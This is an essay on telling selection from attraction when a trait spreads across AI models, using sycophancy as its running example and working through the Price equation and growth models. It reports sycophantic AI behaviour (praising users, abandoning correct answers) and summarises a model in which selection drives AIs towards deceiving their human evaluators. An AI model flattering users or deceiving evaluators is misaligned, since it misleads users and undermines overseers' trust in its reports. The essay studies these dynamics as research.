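# Telling selection from attraction when a trait spreads across AI models

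## What it means for a trait to be selected or rebuilt across AI models

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter its users by praising their work, taking their side in a quarrel, or dropping a correct answer when they object to it. The literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models repeat a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones, and Sharma and colleagues, who studied sycophancy in five assistants. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

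Flattery could have become this common in two ways. Perhaps assistants differed at the start in how much they flattered, users stayed with the flattering ones, and developers built their next models from those that had kept their users. Flattery then spread because flattering models had more descendants, which is selection. Or perhaps every new model learns from human ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Training then produces flattery anew in each model, whatever its predecessor was like. This is attraction, and it works even if no model has more descendants than another.

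Counting flattering models isn't enough to distinguish selection from attraction. Suppose three of ten assistants flatter. Under selection, developers might build two successors from each of those three and only four from the other seven, with every successor keeping its parent's manner. Six of the ten new models then flatter. Under attraction, each assistant has exactly one successor, but training turns three of the seven plain ones into flatterers, so again six of the ten flatter. The difference matters to anyone who wants fewer flattering models. If selection caused the increase, it helps to stop rewarding flattering models with users and successors. If attraction caused it, withdrawing those models achieves little, because the next round of training restores the trait.

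### The terms

A *trait* is a measurable property of a model that can differ between models, such as how often it agrees with a user who is wrong, its use of a stock metaphor, or its tendency to answer in English whatever the language of the question. A *population of models* is the set of models counted at a given time, such as every model in a public repository. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer or one base model that descend from one another through weights, data or training recipe, such as Meta's Llama models and the variants that outsiders have made from them. A *lineage* is a single line of descent from a model to its successors, such as from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4.

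A *descendant* is a model made from another. The maker may fine-tune the original model (train it further on extra data), merge it with another model by averaging their weights, distil it (train a new "student" model on its output), or replace it with a successor at the same company. *Fitness* is the number of descendants a model leaves, or its share of the next generation. By the first measure, a base model with forty fine-tuned variants has a fitness of forty.

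Several processes can change how common a trait is:

- *Selection* changes a trait's frequency because models that have it leave more or fewer descendants, as when developers keep building on the assistants that flatter.
- *Attraction*, which some authors call biased transformation, changes it because each act of copying or retraining shifts the trait in the same direction. If retraining moves one model's rate of agreeing with wrong users up from 20% to 60%, and another's down from 90% to 60%, then 60% is the *attractor*.
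- *Drift* is change by chance in a small population. If only two of five base models handle Swahili well and both of their developers happen to go bankrupt, the skill disappears, though nobody judged it useless.
- *Borrowing* moves a trait between families. A start-up trains its model on the answers of another company's assistant, and the same stock phrases turn up in both.
- *Developer-directed change* is deliberate: a company reads complaints about flattery and retrains or re-instructs its assistant to stop.

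### Where the two ideas come from

Both explanations come from the study of human culture. In 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published mathematical models that treat cultural traits much as population genetics treats genes. People pass on variants, with errors, and each variant becomes more or less common over the generations. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended this approach in 1985 with rules for whom and what people choose to copy. In this tradition, faithful copying keeps a trait stable, and people's choices among variants make one of them common.

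The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in a 1996 book, put less weight on copying. A person who hears a folktale tells a new version of it, built from what she understood and what she finds memorable. If many tellers alter the tale in similar ways, their versions cluster around one form, and the tale stays recognisable although hardly anyone repeats it exactly. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student who knows the spelling writes the word correctly in her notes, whereas pure copying would have preserved the error. Similarly, they note that a child can imitate the sound of "dog" but has to infer its meaning from a few examples.

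Claidière and colleagues also state that a population undergoes Darwinian selection only if its members reproduce and show variation, heritability and differences in fitness. Attraction does not require these conditions. The paper treats selection as a special case of attraction, which is one position in a dispute over whether the two explanations compete.

AI models can inherit traits by copying or rebuild them. Somebody who fine-tunes an open model starts from an exact copy of its weights, which is more faithful inheritance than almost anything in human culture. A company that trains a successor from scratch copies no weights, so whatever the old and new models have in common must come from shared data, methods and tests, or from the old model's output. That looks much more like Sperber's folktale. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation is not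 naturally present in modern AI, because models that minimise the same loss on the same data are under "convergent pressure". If so, selection would have almost nothing to act on. This seems too strong for open models, which thousands of people fine-tune on different data for different purposes, but it's a reasonable worry about a handful of large assistants that learn from much the same text.

### What reproduction can mean for a model

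Biologists can usually count offspring, but for AI models we first have to decide what counts as an offspring, and there are at least four reasonable definitions. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same trait. Suppose an open model flatters little and a closed commercial assistant flatters a lot.

| What counts as reproduction | Open model, little flattery | Closed assistant, much flattery | Flattery seems to |
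|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 900 | 0 | lower fitness |
| Distilled students | 5 | 40 | raise fitness |
| Successors at the same developer | 1 | 1 | make no difference |
| Share of use | 1% | 30% | raise fitness |

Derivatives are the easiest to count. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), Hugging Face passed three million models by 2026, and most models in public repositories are fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few foundation models. But this count is zero for every closed model, however popular, so it partly measures openness. Closed models can still have many students, because distillation needs only a model's answers. A student may also have several teachers, and then somebody has to decide how to divide the credit among them.

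If a company always replaces its flagship model with one new flagship, every model in the line has a fitness of exactly one, so selection in this sense can't happen. Any change along the line comes from training or from the developer's decisions. Selection is possible only if we also count the candidate versions that the company trains and discards, which makes it a question about what happens within the training run. If we instead measure a trait by its share of use, the unit is the conversation rather than the model. When users move from a plain assistant to a flattering one, a larger share of all conversations contains flattery, even though nobody has trained anything.

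Measuring fitness over six months may also give a different answer about which traits selection favours than measuring it over five years. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) separates a program's immediate fitness from its *lineage exponent*, the long-run average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. A model with a thousand derivatives that nobody develops further has high immediate fitness but a low lineage exponent, while a neglected model whose only derivative becomes the base for all later models has low immediate fitness but a high lineage exponent.

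### How recent papers turn models into populations

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applied the conditions for evolution by natural selection to AIs and to other things that change over time, including memes, legal systems and car designs. If car designs qualify, the conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them is little evidence of how much selection contributed to any particular change.

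*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) defines the organism as a whole trained model with frozen weights, and the population as all existing models and their variants. Reproduction covers fine-tuning, distillation and next-generation training, and fitness is performance across many benchmarks. Learning within one training run counts as development, like an animal's growth, and not as selection. A set of lineages forms a Darwinian population if descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, the lineages vary, and more successful models are more likely to become parents.

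This last condition matters most. Benchmark performance is a predictor of how many descendants a model will have, and calling it fitness assumes the prediction is right without checking it. Dalla Riva acknowledges this gap and considers the assumptions more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny transformers than for the commercial market. In one such laboratory population, selection produced a weak but persistent improvement over the generations.

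The paper also distinguishes two sets of pressures, or "ecologies". Next-token prediction shapes each model during its training. Benchmarks, deployment and user preferences affect which lineages developers keep and build on. This distinction is similar to the one between attraction and selection, since a prediction task that all models share can rebuild the same features in each, while developers use evaluations to choose among finished models. Post-training blurs the distinction because developers use evaluation criteria to train the model itself.

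In the model that Harris proposes, AIs design their own successors, and fitness is the amount of computing that humans allocate to each program's descendants. Humans thus control who reproduces, but not what the offspring are like. A trait is a yes-or-no property, and the number of programs that have it in the next generation is a sum of two parts:

models with trait T at time *t*+1 = Σ (over parents with T) *y* · *f* · *q* + Σ (over parents without T) *y* · *f* · *q*

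Here *y* is the amount of each parent program in the population, *f* its fitness, and *q* the chance that its offspring has the trait. Under selection, the three flattering assistants from the earlier example have *f* = 2 and *q* = 1, and the seven plain ones have *q* = 0, which gives 6 + 0. Under attraction, every *f* is 1 and the flattering assistants still have *q* = 1, but the plain ones have *q* = 3/7, which gives 3 + 3, the same total. Harris calls the second sum an immigration term. Because of this term, his simple growth formulas hold for lineages but not for traits in general. The Price equation makes a related split for the average of any measured quantity.

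Harris also derives a result relevant to flattery. Suppose that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving its human evaluators, that the two evolve independently, that fitness has an upper limit, and that every program has some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. Then the population moves towards the maximum of both capability and deception. Flattery could be the form of deception wherever human judgment decides which models get descendants. The assumptions are strong, though, and Harris's model can't represent borrowing because it leaves out merging and any exchange between AIs.

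Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection among existing variants, which they call Darwinian, with "Lamarckian" evolution, in which models also learn and pass on what they have learned. This learning is effectively attraction, though they do not call it that. After the environment changes, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the well-adapted type is rare at the start. Learning removes this dependence because each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Shrinking the loss from poor adaptation to 1% of its initial size takes an expected 223 generations if that fraction is 0.01, and 22 if it is 0.10.

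Attraction and selection can each do harm, though neither is inherently harmful. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent given the wrong target reaches it through learning and search, and more search gets it there faster. A rating scheme that rewards agreement would set such a target. Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population in this model, but slowly if the wrong target is close to the right one. In Harris's model, selection does the damage because it rewards deception.

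Gilestro studies drift. A "child" model trains on a finite sample of its parent's output, and rare items go missing by accident, just as rare surnames vanish from small villages. With *n* samples per generation, the expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* each time, so with 200 samples about 61% of it remains after a hundred generations. The population that drifts here consists of training samples, not models. Gilestro then measured how far real networks depart from pure chance. Small sequence generators spread probability onto items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than chance alone would cause, while an image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and lost it faster. Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one directional term to the copying step, and that term is a measured attraction, though only in small systems.

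All of these accounts have to say who controls reproduction. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that copy themselves, with variation that their copies inherit. The simplest of them already copies itself too well to show whether selection can improve it, so the paper also describes a deliberately poor copier that was left to evolve in a population. Commercial models reproduce only through developers. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without them. Maarten Boudry draws a similar line between domestication and blind evolution in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and thinks his opponents overstate how close blind evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry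 invoke the precautionary principle.

The breeder scenario is currently the relevant one for flattery, and it makes changes directed by developers hard to classify as selection or attraction. In response to the same complaint, a company might withdraw a flattering model, which changes the model's fitness, or retrain it, which changes what its descendants are like.

### Four proposed signatures

Four kinds of observation might tell selection and attraction apart:

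1. *Correlation with reproductive success.* If selection spreads a trait, models that have it leave more descendants than similar models that lack it.
2. *Convergence whatever the starting frequency.* If attraction is at work, populations in which the trait starts out rare and populations in which it starts out common end up at about the same level.
3. *Persistence within one lineage.* If training rebuilds a trait, it stays in a single line of successors, or returns to it, even where no rival models compete with that line.
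4. *Response to changed incentives.* If selection maintains a trait, its frequency shifts when the rewards for deploying models that have it change, even though training stays as it was.

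## Splitting trait change into two terms with the Price equation

If we know how many descendants each model left, we can check whether a trait is associated with leaving more descendants. In 1970, George Price published an equation that shows how much such an association contributes to a trait's spread. It splits the change in the trait's average into one term for differences in how many descendants the parents leave and another for differences between parents and their own descendants.

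Price meant his equation to apply well beyond biology. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, retells Price's example of a shopper who picks the good apples out of a grocer's stock. The apples in her basket are better on average than those in the shop, so she has selected on quality. Mann then supposes that she handles every apple before choosing and that handling spoils them a little, so each apple in the basket is also worse than it was on the shelf. The equation separates the rise in average quality due to her choosing from the fall due to her handling.

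### Deriving the identity

Take *N* parent models and all their descendants one generation later, and suppose for now that every descendant has exactly one parent. Four quantities describe parent number *i*:

- *z*ᵢ is its trait value, such as the share of wrong claims it agrees with.
- *w*ᵢ is its fitness, here its number of descendants.
- *z*ᵢ′ is the average trait value of its descendants.
- Δ*z*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ is the shift from the parent to its descendants.

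A bar marks an unweighted average over the parents, so z̄ is their average trait value and w̄ is their average number of descendants. E( ) is the same average, applied to the expression in brackets. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*) = E(*wz*) − w̄z̄, is positive if models with higher trait values tend to leave more descendants and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

Parent *i* has *w*ᵢ descendants with an average value of *z*ᵢ′, so their values add up to *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ′. Adding this up over all parents and dividing by the total number of descendants gives the average of the new generation:

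z̄′ = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ′ / Σ *w*ᵢ = E(*wz*′)/w̄

Since *z*′ is *z* + Δ*z*, this average has two pieces:

z̄′ = E(*wz*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Now subtract the old average z̄, written as w̄z̄/w̄ so that it fits over the same denominator:

Δz̄ = [E(*wz*) − w̄z̄]/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

The square bracket is the covariance, which leaves the Price equation:

**Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄**

The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. Every average here divides by *N*. A spreadsheet's "sample" covariance divides by *N* − 1, so if you use it, the two terms will not add up to the total change.

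None of these steps makes any assumption about how models reproduce. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, says that the equation follows from definitions alone and therefore predicts nothing. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues had compared it to a footballer who says his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is. *The Value of Price* is less favourable, concluding that the equation describes evolutionary change but explains nothing by itself. Both views seem right for AI models. The equation doesn't explain why flattering models have more descendants, but we can use it to calculate how much of the rise in flattery was due to selection.

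The equation also covers yes-or-no traits. If 1 stands for having the trait and 0 for lacking it, the average is the trait's frequency. In the earlier example of ten assistants, the whole rise of 0.3 is in the selection term in the first case and in the transmission term in the second. For traits with more than two types, such as the stock metaphor a model uses most, Mann derives a version that tracks the distribution of types.

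### One rise, three histories

Four models have trait values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.4. They leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 descendants, and each descendant's value is 0.1 higher than its parent's. The new generation therefore has two models at 0.3 and six at 0.7, and its average is 0.6.

The average number of descendants, w̄, is 2. E(*wz*) is (0.2 + 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.8)/4 = 1.0, so the covariance is 1.0 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the selection term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. E(*w*Δ*z*) is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.2, so the transmission term is also 0.2/2 = 0.1. Selection and transmission each caused half the rise.

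Suppose instead that all four models leave two descendants each, and every descendant is 0.2 above its parent. Four descendants are then at 0.4 and four at 0.8, and the average is again 0.6. The covariance is zero because every parent has the same fitness, so the whole rise comes from transmission. The average can also reach 0.6 when selection acts against the trait, for example if the two low models leave three descendants each, the two high ones leave one each, and every descendant is 0.3 above its parent.

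| Descendants of the four models | Shift from parent to descendant | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.6 |

Somebody who sees only the averages, 0.4 and then 0.6, can't tell these histories apart.

Researchers who study culture faced this problem first. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André and colleagues, 2014) builds a framework on the Price equation because the field had no agreed formal definition of selection or fitness for culture. Nettle, who co-wrote that paper, defines a person's cultural fitness in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) as the number of people in the next generation whom that person influences, whether or not they are relatives. He simulated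 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were.

In Nettle's first scenario, singers with simple songs attracted more learners, and learners copied without bias. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to more than cancel the virtuosos' advantage. Song complexity fell in all three scenarios, and the curves look almost identical.

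Researchers have mistakenly inferred selection from curves like these. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) describes a study that attributed the spread of regular past-tense verbs to "selection in language evolution". The study showed only that the regular forms became more common, which biased transformation would also produce.

### What a correlation with descendants shows

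Nettle defines selection as a non-zero covariance between trait and fitness. This makes the fitness correlation a strong test in one direction. If flattering models left no more descendants than plain ones over some period, by a given way of counting descendants, then selection did not raise the average level of flattery in that period, and any rise came from the transmission term.

A positive covariance doesn't show that selection had a large effect, even when trait and descendants are strongly correlated. In the first row of the table the correlation is perfect, yet transmission accounted for half the change. Gardner, following Price, writes the covariance as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, so selection requires variation among the models. If the four models had started at 0.38, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.42 and left the same 1, 1, 3 and 3 descendants, the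 correlation would still be perfect, but the selection term would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. Transformation, by contrast, works regardless of how much the population varies, as Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) note in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*

Chance can also produce a covariance. Suppose that, purely by luck, two of the four models get three descendants each and the other two get one each. The lucky pair has a one in six chance of being the two models with high trait values, in which case the selection term will be 0.1. To correct for this, Gardner replaces the number of descendants each model left with its expected number, averaged over all possible outcomes. The expected number cannot be observed directly, so in practice the remedy is a large sample. Even a large sample helps less than its size suggests if a few models have most of the descendants.

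The most serious problem is that a trait can be correlated with high fitness without causing it. Suppose that the models that are best at programming also happen to use one stock metaphor often. Developers build on them for their programming ability, and the metaphor spreads too. This is called hitchhiking. The metaphor does covary with fitness, and it spreads because the models that have it leave more descendants, but removing it from one of these models would not reduce its number of descendants.

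The selection term can also be positive because a common cause, such as the publisher, affects both a model's trait and its number of derivatives. Suppose a famous publisher and an unknown one each release four models. Three of the famous publisher's models flatter, and one of the unknown publisher's does. Each famous model gets 100 derivatives and each unknown one gets 10, whether or not it flatters. Flattering models then average 77.5 derivatives and plain ones 32.5. If every derivative keeps its parent's trait, flattery rises from 50% of the parents to 70% of the derivatives (310 of 440). The equation counts the whole rise as selection, even though flattering and plain models from the same publisher get the same number of derivatives.

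Gardner describes how biologists who study groups divide a covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. With publishers as the groups, the part within them is exactly zero here. Biologists also use multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while holding others fixed, to separate influences on fitness that occur together. If the data included programming scores, regression could separate the effect of the metaphor from that of programming skill, but neither method can correct for variables that nobody recorded.

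A causal claim about a trait describes what would happen to a model's descendants if somebody changed that trait and nothing else. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* reports that Jun Otsuka and Samir Okasha gave the Price equation this kind of causal interpretation, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's counterfactual methods. The covariance measures the trait's causal effect only if nothing else that affects fitness varies with the trait. A cleaner test would be to publish two versions of one model that differ only in how much they flatter, under equally obscure names, and count what people build on each.

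Selection through hitchhiking or a common cause is as useful as any other selection for forecasting how common flattery will be next year, as long as the association between flattery and popularity lasts. But if someone wants to reduce flattery, it matters a great deal that flattery didn't cause the popularity, because penalising flattering models would not remove whatever made them popular.

### The records that the split needs

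According to Nettle, a researcher applying the equation needs to know which ancestors influenced which descendants and how strongly, as well as the trait values of everyone in both generations. For models, this means recording the parents, counting every parent's descendants, and measuring the trait the same way in both generations.

The calculation has to include models that left no descendants. Suppose the two models at 0.2 have no descendants and the two at 0.6 have two each, all exact copies. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, entirely by selection. But a researcher who lists only models with at least one derivative will find an average of 0.6 among both parents and descendants, and will conclude that the average had not changed. This is a risk with data from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where family trees are built from derivatives that name their parent, so a model that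 nobody built on is easy to overlook.

Testers must also give both generations the same test. If they measured flattery with mild objections in the parents and forceful ones in the descendants, every descendant might look 0.1 more compliant than its parent, and the transmission term would include that difference as though training had caused it.

Noise in the test causes a subtler error when developers choose parents by their scores. Some of the top-scoring models did well by chance, and their descendants will score lower when tested. This makes the selection term too high and the transmission term too low by the same amount, so the error doesn't show up in the total. Retesting the parents after developers have chosen them, and using the new scores, would remove most of the problem.

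Few people outside a company have such records for its commercial assistants. The records for a single training run can be complete, so researchers have been able to measure the equation's terms during reinforcement learning.

### What else is in the transmission term

The transmission term includes every change that the covariance leaves out, so it does not measure attraction alone. It changes when a company deliberately retrains its assistant to flatter less, when a start-up borrows phrases from a rival's outputs, and when sampling accidents affect the training data. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the equation to online communities, makes the opposite mistake by labelling all the non-selective processes "stochastic forces", although they include biased transmission, which pushes in one direction. A transmission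 term is evidence of attraction only if many parents with different starting values shift towards the same value.

Fitness also enters the transmission term, because the equation weights each parent's shift by its number of descendants. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, separates the two influences. In the notation used here, his result is

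E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄ = E(Δ*z*) + Cov(*w*, Δ*z*)/w̄

where E(Δ*z*) is the average shift with every parent counted equally. The extra covariance is zero if all models shift by the same amount, as in the table above. Under attraction they don't, because models far from the attractor move further than models close to it.

Suppose that the four models again start at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 and leave 1, 1, 3 and 3 descendants, but that retraining now brings every descendant to exactly 0.6. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The selection term is 0.1, as before. The transmission term is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0)/4, divided by 2, which is also 0.1. The selection term therefore accounts for half of the rise. But if every model had left two descendants, the average would still have reached 0.6, since retraining takes every model there. Selection made no difference to the outcome, even though the selection term is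 0.1.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* divides the change in another correct way. It adds the covariance between fitness and the *descendants'* trait values to the unweighted average shift. All the descendants in this example have the same value, so the covariance is zero and the shift accounts for the full 0.2. Price's version treats developers as choosing parent models first and then retraining them, while the alternative treats them as retraining every model before choosing. Both versions add up to the total change, and the equation gives no reason to prefer either. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* makes a similar argument about a condition for the evolution of altruism that biologists derive from Price's work. Many versions of the rule are correct, but a version is meaningful only together with a model that fits the system.

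Mesoudi raises a further difficulty, which he credits to the biologist Franz Weissing. Strictly, the second term equals transformation only if selection is very weak and doesn't depend on how common the variants are. Weissing's argument treats fitness itself as the trait. The first term is then the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, which can't be negative, so average fitness could never fall if the second term were zero. Average fitness sometimes falls in nature even though genes copy faithfully, so the second term must include something besides copying errors, such as a change in the environment.

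For AI models, the transmission term is most clearly misleading when a trait depends on the competition. A model's rating on a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers will fall as better rivals arrive. An exact copy made a year later would have a lower rating than its parent had, and the equation would count the drop as transmission although no weight had changed. Strong selection makes this worse because it replaces many of the rivals within one generation. A model's rate of agreement with a fixed set of wrong claims doesn't depend on its rivals, which is a good reason to prefer that measure. Mesoudi thinks selection in human culture is rarely weak and often depends on how common a trait is, so he doesn't base his own analysis on the equation.

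### Models with several parents

The derivation assumed that every descendant has one parent. Merged and distilled models can have several, and a model trained from scratch may have no identifiable parent. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives a form of the equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, accounts for migration, and includes Price's equation as a special case.

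The extra piece comes from counting along links instead of along models. Let *p* be the number of parents a descendant has, and take the average shift over all parent–descendant links. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + (average shift per link) − Cov(*p*, *z*′)/p̄

where *z*′ is now the trait value of a single descendant and the last covariance runs over the descendants. Suppose model A is at 0.2 and model B at 0.6. Each has one fine-tuned copy that keeps its value, and a merge of the two comes out at 0.7. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Both parents have two links, so the selection term is zero. The shifts along the four links are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.15. That is too much, because the merged model counts twice, once for each parent. The last term subtracts the excess of 0.05 and leaves the correct 0.1. Models without parents have *p* = 0 and enter through the same term, much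 as immigrants enter a population.

The analyst still has to decide which models count as parents. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set‑mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to links that hold only to some degree, which might suit a student model that took a tenth of its training data from one assistant. The analyst would still need a way to set those degrees. Nettle repeats Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A model trained on a large part of the public web, including text written by dozens of earlier assistants, is close to that point. There is no defensible way to count those assistants' descendants, so there is no fitness value to correlate with a trait.

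## What selection and attraction predict about the course of change

If we can't count descendants, we can't apply the Price equation, but we may still know what share of new models had a trait at several dates. Selection and attraction predict that this share will change differently over time, at least while the trait is rare.

### Two growth models

Let *p* be the share of models that have the trait. In the simplest model of selection, a model with the trait leaves 1 + *s* descendants for every one that a model without it leaves, and all descendants keep their parent's trait. Models with the trait then contribute *p*(1 + *s*) to the next generation and the others contribute 1 − *p*, which together make 1 + *sp*. The new share is

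**p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp)**

In the simplest model of attraction, all models leave the same number of descendants. Retraining gives the trait to a fraction *m* of the descendants whose parents lacked it, and no descendant loses it:

**p′ = p + m(1 − p)**

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, a trait that starts in 1% of models spreads like this:

| Generation | Share under selection | Share under attraction |
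|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 27.9% | 88.0% |
| 30 | 70.6% | 95.8% |
| 40 | 93.7% | 98.5% |

The trait passes one half after 26 generations under selection and 7 under attraction. If it starts at 30% instead, it needs 5 generations under selection and 4 under attraction. A low start delays the trait much more under selection than under attraction. The two strengths are arbitrary, and a larger *s* would speed selection up, but this difference doesn't depend on the exact values.

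Selection multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by the same factor, here 1.2, in every generation. This adds little when the trait is rare, so the trait gains only 0.2 percentage points in a generation when 1% of models have it, but about 4.5 when nearly half do. Attraction converts a tenth of the models that lack the trait, so its gain is largest when hardly any model has it.

If no model has the trait, selection has nothing to multiply and the trait never appears, whereas attraction produces it in 10% of models after one generation. Chance widens this difference in small populations. Suppose that a single model has the trait, and that the number of direct descendants it and each of its descendants leave follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for random counts) with a mean of 1.2. Its line will die out about two times in three, despite the advantage. Attraction would soon bring back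 a trait lost by chance.

### What the starting frequency can show

The second proposed signature of attraction is that populations end up at about the same level whether the trait started out rare or common. This is weak evidence, because in the growth models attraction takes the trait to 100% from any start, and constant selection does the same from any start above zero. After 60 generations, more than 99% of the AI models have the trait in each of the four populations just described, which started at 1% and 30% under each process.

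The end state is more informative if it lies in the middle. Suppose that retraining pulls models towards a state in which 60% have the trait. Populations that start at 10% then rise and populations that start at 90% fall. Constant selection can't do both, since it favours either the trait or its absence. Selection can do both if it favours the trait when it is rare and penalises it when it is common, as might happen if users enjoy a stock joke while few assistants tell it but tire of it once most do. So a middle level that populations approach from both sides rules out constant selection, but not selection that depends on how common the trait is. Experimenters have measured such levels in language models by passing text from one model to the next, where no model can leave more descendants than another.

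A better test is whether the trait appears where no model had it before, since selection alone can't produce a new trait. This requires checking enough models to be confident that the trait was absent. If 1% of models have a trait, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes a sample of about 300 to bring that down to 5%. A population can also borrow a trait from outside, or a developer can add it deliberately. The appearance of a new trait therefore points to attraction mainly when it happens in several populations that had no contact with each other and nobody was aiming for it.

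The speed of change at low frequency also gives us a number to check. Suppose a trait goes from 1% of new models to half of them in eight generations. Its odds have risen 99-fold, or by a factor of 1.78 per generation. Under selection alone, models with the trait must therefore have left 78% more descendants than the others in each generation. Even rough counts of derivatives are enough to judge whether that is plausible. Attraction could produce the same rise with an *m* of only 0.08.

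### Population size and separate groups

Both growth models leave out chance and treat the population as well mixed. Mesoudi simulated selection and biased transformation, his term for attraction, without these simplifications.

In Mesoudi's first simulation, the trait is a number between 0 and 100, and the population starts with values close to 10. New individuals replace all the old ones at every step. With probability *s*, a newcomer copies whoever has the highest value, and otherwise copies somebody at random. Copying adds a small random error. To simulate attraction, Mesoudi skews this error so that it raises the value more often than it lowers it.

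Both processes took the trait to its maximum. Under selection the average rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, in an S-shaped curve. Under attraction it rose at a constant rate until it reached the maximum, a curve Mesoudi calls r-shaped. The attraction model above also has no slow start, but its r-shape is slightly different because its gains shrink as fewer AI models are left to convert.

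Under selection, larger populations also reached the maximum sooner, while under attraction population size made no difference. In attraction, each individual transforms what she copies in the same way however many others there are. Size matters for selection because a larger population typically contains better examples to copy. Among 10 values scattered around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is typically about 1.5 above the average, and among 1,000 it is about 3.2 above. Mesoudi suggests using this difference as a clue to which process is at work. Population size seems to affect the development of technology but not that of folktales, which would fit selection for technology and transformation for folktales.

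I doubt this clue would work well for AI models. The prediction depends on a rule of copying the best, and it disappears in the growth model above, where *s* is fixed and population size is not in the formula. Large families of open models also differ from small ones in other ways, such as the skill of the people who work on them.

In Mesoudi's second simulation, transformation and selection work against each other. Transformation favours a trait called X, which is intuitive but useless, as bloodletting was in medicine. Selection favours three series of increasingly useful traits, A, B and C, with five steps each. Each step requires the one before it, and the steps in C are the most useful. The simulation has three groups of ten individuals, who normally copy only members of their own group.

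- With transformation alone, all three groups settled on X.
- With selection alone, the groups typically diverged, since each climbed whichever series it had happened to start on.
- With selection and a little migration, all three groups converged on the last step of C.

When Mesoudi ran both processes together, groups built up useful traditions for a while and then fell back to X.

Borrowing between AI companies corresponds to migration. If several companies' assistants share a trait, and the companies train on one another's outputs, selection plus borrowing explains the similarity as well as attraction does. Selection can also produce similarity without contact, if there is one best solution that every company finds. Divergence doesn't prove selection either, because groups that face different conditions may transform a trait in different directions.

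Mesoudi recommends checking the history for earlier, less effective versions of the shared trait, which should exist if selection produced it. His example is the sound holes of the violin, which were round in the 10th century and had become f-shaped by the 18th, and the sound improved greatly. A study of their dimensions showed that the changes between generations of makers were small enough to be accidents of craftsmanship, and found no sign that makers were steering the shape towards better sound. Makers copied the violins that happened to sound better. Two 19th-century makers who designed new shapes from scientific principles ended up with worse instruments. For AI models, the corresponding sign of selection would be differences between parents and descendants that scatter in both directions.

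### The shape of the curve

Selection can produce an S-shaped curve, but such curves also arise without it, for instance when individuals differ in how strongly they transform what they learn. Mesoudi therefore warns against inferring selection from an S-shaped curve and attraction from an r-shaped one, as some researchers have done.

Suppose ten companies each adopt a new way of training on user ratings that makes any assistant flatter its users. One company adopts it in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth. The share of assistants that flatter users is then 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%. These shares form an S-shaped curve, although no assistant has more descendants than another and the companies don't copy each other's models.

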